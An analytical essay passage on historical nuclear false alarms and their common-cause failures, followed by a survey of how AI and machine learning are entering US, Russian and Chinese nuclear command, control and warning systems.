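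The cause of the 1979 alarm is still not fully known. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack was part of a software test and nobody could explain why it moved into the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it.

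NORAD officers had foreseen the danger and asked for a separate computer on which to test software, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. Brown told Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer without advance coordination and warning had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. On 5 March 1980, software at a new radar site classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone involved knew a test was under way and recognised both errors immediately. This advance knowledge was good preparation, but it did not keep the test data separate from the live data.

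### A failed chip, May and June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A small computer at NORAD, called a multiplexer, assembled them. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in this computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a routine line check could arrive as a warning of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

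The first sign came on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's display for six seconds. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display that morning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly reported by the early-warning radars. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had apparently all landed already.

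Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense, and each post was seeing different numbers. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically set off protective measures, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

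NORAD then changed its software to catch the error if it recurred, and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault. On 6 June the fault came back, the new software did not stop it, and false warnings went out on the live lines again. SAC sent its crews to start their engines a second time. NORAD reported almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes. Odom told Brzezinski in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980) that the alarm had stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) lists it as one, probably by mistake.

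NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout because the data it displayed did not pass through the multiplexer. This let NORAD truthfully tell SAC that it saw no missiles, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

The 1980 fault was easier to spot than the 1979 one because it was random and affected each post's messages differently. Officers could have discovered it just by comparing screens over the telephone. In 1979 the false attack was realistic and came from one shared source, so officers would have learned very little by comparing displays. They needed direct lines from the sensors, but not every post had a direct line from every sensor. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four command posts. The radars that would first have picked up intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD,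 whose computers processed it for the other three posts. For missiles coming from the Soviet Union, SAC could therefore check NORAD's processed picture against the satellites but had no direct radar data.

Engineers never proved the cause beyond doubt. A contractor, Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip was responsible, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The fault became a warning of attack only because the line checks looked like attack messages and no software compared the outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. GAO attributed the failure to the lack of these software checks.

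### What changed afterwards

NORAD's most important immediate equipment change was switching to a backup computer that bypassed the multiplexer and used completely different hardware and software. But the switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail.

Its engineers changed the line checks to a format that contained no missile numbers. They added software to trace each message as it was prepared, and a *cyclic redundancy check*, which attaches a number calculated from the message's contents so that the receiver can tell if the message changed on the way. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other command posts, with an alarm whenever a real warning message went out. The command posts kept voice lines open all the time so that they could quickly compare what they saw.

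SAC also changed its rules. Before June 1980, its duty officer had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with the data arriving directly from the sensors. At least for this early precaution, SAC moved from acting on a warning from either channel towards acting only when both agreed (see the earlier voting table).

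By 1981, according to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to approve every warning message before it went out. This made a false warning less likely, but it also meant that every true warning had to pass through one person or office. GAO did not discuss what would happen if that person were slow or could not be reached.

NORAD had earlier failed to get money for a separate test facility, but it now got one to keep tests away from live warnings. The facility cost $16 million and had computers that did the same job as those in Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the commander who judges whether an attack is under way should remain separate from the one responsible for responding. They thought the two jobs called for different judgements under extreme pressure, though they noted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

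Other shared weaknesses took longer to fix. The computers in Cheyenne Mountain had no uninterruptible power supply, so one electrical problem could affect the main system and its backups together. GAO had reported the need for one before 1981. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had also made NORAD use the same standard computers as other military commands, although these were poorly suited to processing warnings in real time. GAO asked for NORAD to be exempted. Four years later, GAO testified that the system still used incompatible computers, that the power supply would not be ready until November 1985, and that false events had not stopped (summarised in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

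### Two alarms in Moscow

Less is known about Soviet and Russian alarms, and most of what is known comes from participants' memories. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, judged the warning false. Investigators later concluded that, in a rare alignment, sunlight reflected from high clouds had interfered with a satellite (UPI, 2019).

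The satellite and the computers that processed its data shared the fault, so several alerts on Petrov's screen were no better evidence of an attack than one. By his own account, the system reported one missile and then four more, and he did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new. Ground radars could provide an independent check only several minutes later, so he had to judge the warning before the best evidence was available. The radars later detected no missiles, which supported his judgment.

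People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The Russian mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that Soviet leaders would never have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of one system, and that they needed confirmation from radars and intelligence as well. The mission had an interest in making the Soviet system look safe, but its objection is reasonable because Petrov evaluated warnings and had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, the general staff and the political leadership would still have had to decide how to respond within a few minutes and without radar confirmation. Nobody knows what they would have done. Relations with the United States were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, which would have made the warning easier to believe.

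The second alarm came on 25 January 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service and many others. The alarm ended after several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

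The false alarm happened because a letter had not got from one office to another, not because the radar malfunctioned. Extra radars would have tracked the same rocket. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the incident was as dangerous as people usually claim. A president can take part in an alert, and even open the communications equipment for giving orders, without coming near a decision to launch. The more dramatic versions are also harder to accept because only one rocket was in the air and relations with the West were fairly good. Without Russian records, outsiders cannot say how close the alarm came to prompting a decision to launch.

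### Safeguards or luck

American officials usually argued that these alarms showed the safeguards working. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the June incidents brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their account, people had correctly evaluated the false information from the electronics and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, advised Carter to tell the public there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Good evidence supports part of this argument. In both 1979 and 1980, officers became suspicious within a few minutes, for good reasons, and no alarm reached the level of a missile attack conference.

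Brown was less confident in private. He wrote to Carter in June 1980 that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. GAO's auditors were harsher than the senators, writing in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

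Sagan argues that some of the success depended on circumstances nobody controlled. In June 1980, the clear sensor displays were decisive. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, the displays would not have been clear, and in a political crisis officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Alarm counts give a rough estimate of how likely such a coincidence was. Officers dealt with possibly threatening detections about 98 times a year. If these occurred at random times, the chance of one starting during a particular half-hour computer fault was about 1 in 180. The chance would be higher in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and watching each other more closely, and the events would no longer be independent.

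A false warning could also alarm the other side. When SAC crews started their engines in response to one, Soviet officers might have detected the activity on their own sensors and alerted their forces, giving the Americans a real reason for alarm. When reporters asked the Pentagon about this risk in 1980, an unnamed official said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message inaccurate and unacceptable.

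These two readings are hard to weigh because nobody outside government knows how complete the list of incidents is. Brown told Carter that the department had to pursue its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. The Archive published Odom's account of his call about the rocket body only in 2022, in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Governments have reason to hide their most embarrassing failures, which would make the known cases look too reassuring. But alarms dismissed in seconds rarely get into books, so the famous cases are more dramatic than the typical one.

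Several researchers have tried to turn alarm rates into a probability of accidental war. The best-known recent attempt is *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013). They use a *fault tree*, a diagram of the events that must all happen for an accident to occur, and treat false alarms as arriving at random at some average rate. In their model, an accidental war requires a false alarm that passes each stage of checking and a leader who decides to launch because of it. They consider one case in which this could happen at any time and another in which it could happen only during a crisis. Their estimates range from far below 0.1 per cent to several per cent a year.

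Most of that range comes from one number that nobody can measure. In the simplest version of such a model,

annual risk ≈ (serious false alarms per year) × (chance that one leads to a launch)

Hart and Goldwater's figures give about 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year. If one in 10,000 of these would lead to a launch, the risk is about 0.03 per cent a year and 1.3 per cent over fifty years. If one in 100 would, the risk is 2.7 per cent a year and about 74 per cent over fifty years. The record of four conferences without a launch is compatible with both assumptions, and is statistically too short to rule out even a 50 per cent chance of launch at each one.

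A longer record narrows the range of plausible risks, but the range is still wide. There has been no accidental nuclear war in the 66 years since the Thule alarm. If the annual risk had been constant and above about 4.5 per cent, the chance of going that long without one would have been less than 5 per cent. Counting more false alarms would lower the limit on the risk per alarm, but not this limit on the annual risk, which doesn't depend on the number of alarms. The calculation also doesn't correct for survivorship bias, since few people might be left to do it if there had been an accidental nuclear war.

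Alarm counts are more useful for identifying which parts of a system produce errors and how long people take to notice them. The age of the data limits even this use, because Hart and Goldwater's counts stop in June 1980 and cover a computer system that NORAD was already planning to replace.

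## Lost links and blinded sensors

In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers showed commanders missiles that did not exist. A sudden loss of information can also mislead commanders. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have good reason to destroy the warning radars and cut the telephone lines first, so officers who lose contact with a radar have to consider whether it has been destroyed. They can find out only through another channel that is still working.

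### The relay station in Colorado, 24 November 1961

In late 1961, SAC's headquarters near Omaha depended on long-distance lines to NORAD in Colorado Springs and to the new radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in the far north. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article, gives the fullest early account of what went wrong. At about five in the morning, lights on a signal board at SAC indicated trouble with BMEWS. Officers told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to reach Colorado Springs, but those lines were also dead.

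Neither a Soviet attack nor an equipment fault seemed likely. Tension over Berlin was high, but intelligence agencies had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, and SAC had duplicate circuits that in theory could not all fail together. Sabotage was plausible, since extremists had dynamited three microwave towers that May and interrupted SAC's alert network, according to *DEFCON Diaries* (Chiles, 2014). Missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so Power did not wait for an explanation. He ordered all the bombers on alert, which already carried hydrogen bombs, to taxi to the runways and prepare to take off.

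Contact came back after just over four minutes, and SAC learned that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. As a precaution, it let the bombers keep moving. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off. Fryklund stresses that several safeguards remained. Even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, which left at least two hours for checking.

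Later accounts add that SAC also checked by radio. According to a list of close calls by Alan Phillips, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC radioed a B-52 circling near Thule, and its crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Chiles also writes that SAC used short-wave radio. Fryklund does not mention the aircraft. Phillips's list relies heavily on Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, and the later accounts may all go back to Sagan, so this detail may rest on one source. If it is right, the backup that worked was an aircraft with a radio, which did not depend on the telephone network.

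Accounts of the cause differ. According to Phillips, the supposedly independent routes all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Chiles blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, blames an AT&T switch. The Pentagon refused to give the exact cause in 1962, but Fryklund reported that the backup lines had all passed through a single point, apparently because of a design mistake, and had since been separated. The evidence that the lines shared a point is therefore good, but nobody has publicly established what failed there.

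The Air Force had carefully separated the routes further north. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study by Ray, describes two routes from Thule to Colorado Springs. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then commercial microwave links through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, then continued overland on commercial circuits. The second route became fully operational on 15 September 1961, ten weeks before the failure.

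Chiles writes that the failure also cut off Thule's warning data to NORAD's headquarters. If so, two routes that crossed the Arctic by completely different means probably came together in the last few miles. Both ended on commercial circuits into the same city, which is consistent with his account.

### Why losing contact looked like an attack

SAC's confidence in its backups made the loss of contact more alarming. Suppose that two lines are each out of order for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are out for one hour in a million. If the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000, as in the earlier example, and an attack would certainly cut both lines, then losing both means a 91 per cent chance of attack. If both lines also run through a relay station that fails for one hour in 10,000, the chance is only about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that an officer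 who does not know about the relay station could badly overestimate the danger.

One remedy is to give lost contact its own signal. In the 1960s, the United States installed bomb alarms near military sites and cities. The sensors could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and report it before the blast destroyed them. Displays at command posts showed green if all was well, red for an explosion, and yellow if a sensor had failed or lost contact.

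During the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, all the alarms in the affected area should have shown yellow. According to Phillips, circuit errors made two show red, so it looked as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

By 1968, NORAD had three ways to tell whether the Thule radar was still there: a direct radio link, a bomb alarm, and a radio relay through a B-52 on airborne alert. On 21 January that year, the B-52 caught fire and its crew bailed out. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away, where the conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons detonated. There was no nuclear explosion, but Phillips argues that the weapons' design could not rule one out. A nuclear explosion would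 have turned the bomb alarm red and silenced both radio links, just as a successful Soviet attack would have. The aircraft was there as an independent check on the radar, but an accident on board could have defeated the other two checks as well.

### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, a burst of radio noise from the Sun interfered with all three BMEWS radars at once. The main account is *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, a 2016 article in *Space Weather* by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues. Several of them had served as Air Force weather officers.

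The radars, in Alaska, Greenland and England, all operated at 440 megahertz. Nobody measured the Sun's output at that frequency, but observers recorded an extraordinary burst at 606 megahertz, and an instrument at 184 megahertz went off its scale. Knipp and colleagues therefore consider it virtually certain that the noise was also extremely strong at 440. In late May the far north has nearly 24 hours of daylight, with the Sun low in the sky. They calculated that the Sun was in view of all three sites during the burst, and that the Thule radar in Greenland was particularly well aligned with it.

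A radar has to detect faint echoes, and strong noise at its own frequency can drown them out. A hostile jamming transmitter has the same effect, and commanders at the time regarded full-scale jamming of their warning sensors as a potential act of war. They mistook the noise for jamming, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) prepared bombers for takeoff.

NORAD had a small solar forecasting unit, which began in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer and had since moved into Cheyenne Mountain. Its staff used reports from solar observatories, which did not depend on the radars, to persuade senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause. The forecasters reached their conclusion after about ten minutes, according to National Geographic, though that figure seems to come from participants' memories. Knipp told CBS News that the forecasters were still trying to convince the chain of command while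 SAC was putting more aircraft on alert.

The solar flares also disrupted the high-frequency radio that SAC relied on to talk to bombers in the air. Knipp and colleagues argue that bombers would have been difficult or impossible to recall, since crews had orders to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. This appears to conflict with Fryklund's account of the rules in 1962, under which a bomber that heard nothing would have come home. Both accounts can be true if Knipp and colleagues mean crews that had already received an order to attack. In that case, a radio blackout during a precautionary take-off would have been much less dangerous than their article suggests.

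The physical evidence for the storm is excellent, but the evidence for the alert is weak. The main written source is a 1995 presentation, based on Air Force documents from the early 1980s, that calls the event a "near incident" without describing what happened. Knipp and colleagues otherwise rely on the recollections of people who were there or took part in the later analysis, and on online tributes to the forecasters' commander. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says there are no detailed accounts of what each bomber base did, although some crews apparently reached the runway. This evidence is too weak to support the claim in the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* that the country avoided a potential nuclear exchange.

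Solar noise can also make a radar show objects that are not there. Knipp and colleagues quote an Air Force weather history, according to which a radar site reported "multiple inbounds" during a solar flare on 15 July 2002. Infrared satellites now provide a second check, but the same solar storms can send out particles that damage satellites, so dual phenomenology (confirming an attack with two types of sensor) is still partly exposed to a single cause.

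### Fifty missiles out of contact, October 2010

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) notes that the missiles made up one-ninth of the country's land-based missile force.

Five launch control centres ran this group of missiles, normally ten each. Underground cables linked the centres to the silos, and the centres took turns sending electronic queries about each missile's condition. According to Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, one centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot, so the crews received information they could not verify (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine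 compared the resulting jam to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

The crews traced the fault and transferred control of all 50 missiles to a single centre. Lieutenant General Frank Klotz, head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told reporters that normal monitoring returned once the crews isolated the faulty centre and shut it down, which took about 46 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

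Investigators suspected a circuit board, according to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010). In the Associated Press' *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*, Thomas said that the suspect part would fit in a person's hand and that either the part or its installation might be at fault. Early press reports blamed a power failure, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), but the Air Force denied that there had been one. Most of the technical detail comes from Thomas, who spoke within days of the outage, before the Air Force had finished its review.

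The main backup for launching the missiles was airborne launch control, which works by radio. The Air Force did not activate it, because the country was not on high alert. Thomas said the squadron's wartime capability "was never significantly affected", which is plausible because the radio route was separate.

His assurance mainly concerns the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The crews lost reliable information about the state of the missiles and silos, which matters more for "never". Officials said the missiles could not have launched by accident, but the crews' screens showed "launch facility down" warnings, and the Air Force sent security teams with cameras to make sure nobody had broken in. Checking all 50 sites took several hours, far longer than the outage.

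Having five centres protects the squadron against losing one or two of them, but on a shared line each extra centre can also transmit at the wrong time and disrupt the rest. If each centre had a one in 1,000 chance of developing this fault in a given year, the chance that at least one of the five would develop it would be about five in 1,000.

### What a diagram would have shown

The 1961 failure happened because circuits between Omaha and Colorado Springs shared a physical route. A map of the telephone company's cables, towers and relay stations would have shown where the circuits met, but a diagram that drew each one as a separate line would not. Customers who rent circuits, or nowadays computing capacity, often see only that kind of diagram, because the supplier decides how to provide the service. AT&T (1971) later specified a "front door" and a "back door" circuit for SAC's alerting system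 at missile bases, with the second following a different route. Even with such a requirement, someone has to check that the routes stay separate after each repair and rerouting.

In 1967 the three radar sites were thousands of miles apart but shared a common environment. Even a perfect wiring diagram would have shown no path by which one radar could disturb another. A table of each radar's frequency and field of view would have been more useful, because it would have prompted somebody to ask what could affect them all at once. The Air Force had set up its solar forecasting network partly because the Sun and the aurora had already interfered with some of NORAD's radars. But according to the 1995 presentation, agencies outside the weather service did not know about these effects and made decisions without considering them.

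The fault at F.E. Warren was possible because the launch centres relied on a *common timing protocol*, the rule that they take turns on a shared network. A diagram would have shown all five centres joined to the same cables. This might even have looked reassuring, since one centre could take over every missile in the squadron. To find the weakness, an engineer would have had to read the protocol and ask what would happen if one centre broke it. The Air Force had already had a chance to learn the answer, because it believed that similar faults had occurred in the late 1990s at its other two missile bases, Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota.

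## Where AI is entering nuclear command systems

Missile warning systems used automation decades before the current interest in AI. In 1979, NORAD's computers automatically sent warnings to other command posts, which is how the exercise data reached Nebraska and the Pentagon. Whether AI has entered nuclear command therefore depends partly on which software counts as AI.

*Rule-based* software follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as a speed above which it flags an object as a possible missile. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace the reason. *Machine learning* derives its rules from examples. Engineers might give a program thousands of recorded tracks labelled "missile" or "not a missile" and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The program can pick up patterns that engineers didn't think to write down, but it may do badly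 on anything unlike its examples, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. *Foundation models*, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain that missile warning systems rely on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that people then check the result. Planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. The primer opens by claiming that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. This is true of rule-based software but not of foundation models, which did not exist for most of that time. The primer's categories also overlap. Mishra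 and Reiner list *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, among those that always give the same output for the same input, but later describe them as improving with experience.

### Missile warning and tracking

The clearest example of machine learning aimed at missile warning is a project by Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor. In January 2024 the company was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, paths that a computer has wrongly attributed to a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, a task that STRATCOM's 2011 instruction calls discrimination. The article describes the project only as it stood in 2024 and does not say whether the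 Space Force put the software to use, so it is safest to regard the software as a prototype.

NORAD has gone further with data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one assessment. Its Pathfinder system draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, whose data used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner, relying on press coverage from 2021, write that it has helped operators assess threats faster. They present it as part of the defence against incoming nuclear weapons, but they do not say how many of the sensors are missile-warning satellites or radars, so Pathfinder's role in judging a missile attack is uncertain.

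A newer project would combine even more kinds of data. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. It would have to show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would also attach a confidence score to each alert and send data directly to other machines to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The unit wants the software to be able to run with an analyst taking part in each step, with a person supervising, or fully automatically.

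So far this is a request for proposals, which were due on 24 September. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that companies will demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without further competition. The software could therefore move quickly from demonstration to daily use. It would normally receive 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute but would have to handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Such bursts seem most likely during a major attack or fault, so good performance on an ordinary day would be weak evidence of how the software would cope with either.

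Neither article connects the project to NORAD's procedure for assessing a nuclear attack. The same is true of the Space Force's programme for space-based interceptors. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, states that missile defences, tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". Missile defence is separate from nuclear command, but a tracking satellite can supply data to both, so software that the military adopts for interceptors could also come to affect what NORAD sees. This is an inference from how the systems are laid out, and no public document describes it happening.

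### Intelligence, planning and decision support

The Pentagon already uses AI heavily for conventional intelligence and planning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks (2026) that it had recently used AI this way in operations in Iran. This use also matters for nuclear decisions, because an intelligence assessment can reach the President even if the system that produced it is not part of NC3.

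Rhombus Power, a technology company, has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The company also reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine describes this work as part of a wider effort, known as "left of launch", to predict launches and disrupt them beforehand. The article does not show that STRATCOM or NORAD uses the product to assess warnings.

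The main evidence on AI in nuclear planning is what commanders have said. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, announced in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", as reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). A month later, he said that if the President asked how to carry out some action, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also mentioned using AI to process surveillance products and keep track of the state of his forces. He denied that STRATCOM had, or ever would have, anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

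In his written statement to Congress in March 2025, Cotton asked for data scientists with AI expertise and referred to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). The reference to a gap suggests that STRATCOM had not yet adopted much AI in these systems. Cotton also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner see a marked change from the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI.

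At STRATCOM's annual symposium in August 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation effort, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. He listed new missiles, submarines and bombers, the modernisation of NC3, advanced conventional weapons and the integration of AI, but the list alone does not show that the AI is going into NC3.

### Networks, cyber defence and maintenance

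Air Force and Space Force officers described several further uses at a 2025 conference that TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the land-based missiles and bombers, wanted AI to choose the route for an order from the President to the forces. He said signals would travel in "100 different directions", some compromised, and a human operator could not work out which path was safest. This was a proposal, and he named no programme.

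Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data were exactly right. The two positions are compatible, because a person might check an order's content without understanding its route. But that person would not be checking the AI's choice of route, which by Neuman's account nobody could check.

Cyber defence seems to be further along. Scharre and Depp gave AI for NC3 cybersecurity as their example of work continuing in 2026, though they named no product. For maintenance, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same conference that AI could analyse past data to predict failures and plan upgrades. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, associates AI for diagnostics with specific equipment, namely a communications terminal for bomber crews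 and the set of Air Force NC3 equipment designated AN/USQ-225. But she describes areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated", which covers both working software and plans.

Saalman's summary also lists the US national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models, under stockpile management and security. This is the clearest public case of foundation models in the American nuclear enterprise, but it does not involve warning or launch orders.

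| Function | System or programme | Technology | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying launches | Existing warning systems | Rule-based | Fielded | Mishra and Reiner |
| Filtering false tracks | Northrop Grumman software | Machine learning | In development in 2024, now unclear | Agahi |
| Fusing sensor data | NORAD's Pathfinder | Machine learning | In use by 2021 | Mishra and Reiner |
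| Fusing space and missile data | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Machine learning and other methods | Request for proposals, 2026 | Military Times |
| Strategic prediction | Rhombus Power platform | Unspecified AI | Under contract, no known NC3 role | The New Republic |
| Planning and decision support | Unnamed STRATCOM tools | Unspecified AI | In development in 2024 | TWZ |
| Routing orders | None named | Unspecified AI | Proposal, 2025 | TWZ |
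| Cyber defence | None named | Unspecified AI | Work continuing in 2026 | War on the Rocks |
| Diagnostics | Bomber crew terminal, AN/USQ-225 | Unspecified AI | Uncertain | Saalman |
| Stockpile management | OpenAI models at national laboratories | Foundation models | In use, outside NC3 | Saalman |

### Russia, China and other nuclear states

The most famous automated nuclear system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter (also called Dead Hand), contains no machine learning. It was deployed during the Cold War so that the country could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a hard-coded, rule-based system that monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the high leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it, so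 the launch decision still involved a person.

Perimeter addressed a real single point of failure, since one strike on Moscow might otherwise have prevented any order from reaching the forces. But a single fault could in principle satisfy both of Perimeter's conditions, much as the 1965 blackout silenced some American bomb alarms and turned others red. Nobody has reported a similar event in Perimeter, and the official at the end of the chain was presumably there partly to catch such a fault.

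Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a state that automates its launch decisions to make threats. They asked over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, if an automated system would carry it out. This is evidence of how people react to a hypothetical threat, not evidence that Russia is building such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step.

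Most evidence on China comes from technical journals, news reports and industry sources, because official documents give few details. Saalman's survey links AI to Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and nuclear-capable bombers, where it supports decision-making and situational awareness. She is more tentative about the command network itself, writing that AI would "ostensibly" help China's missile force sift data and pass on timely analysis. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University was hopeful, arguing that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other. Officials speak more freely about conventional war. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing strikes on Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose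 nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

India appears to use AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni, but Saalman finds that its officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications. There is even less evidence on the use of AI in the British, French, Pakistani, Israeli and North Korean command systems. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how countries integrate AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret".

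### Why assessments differ

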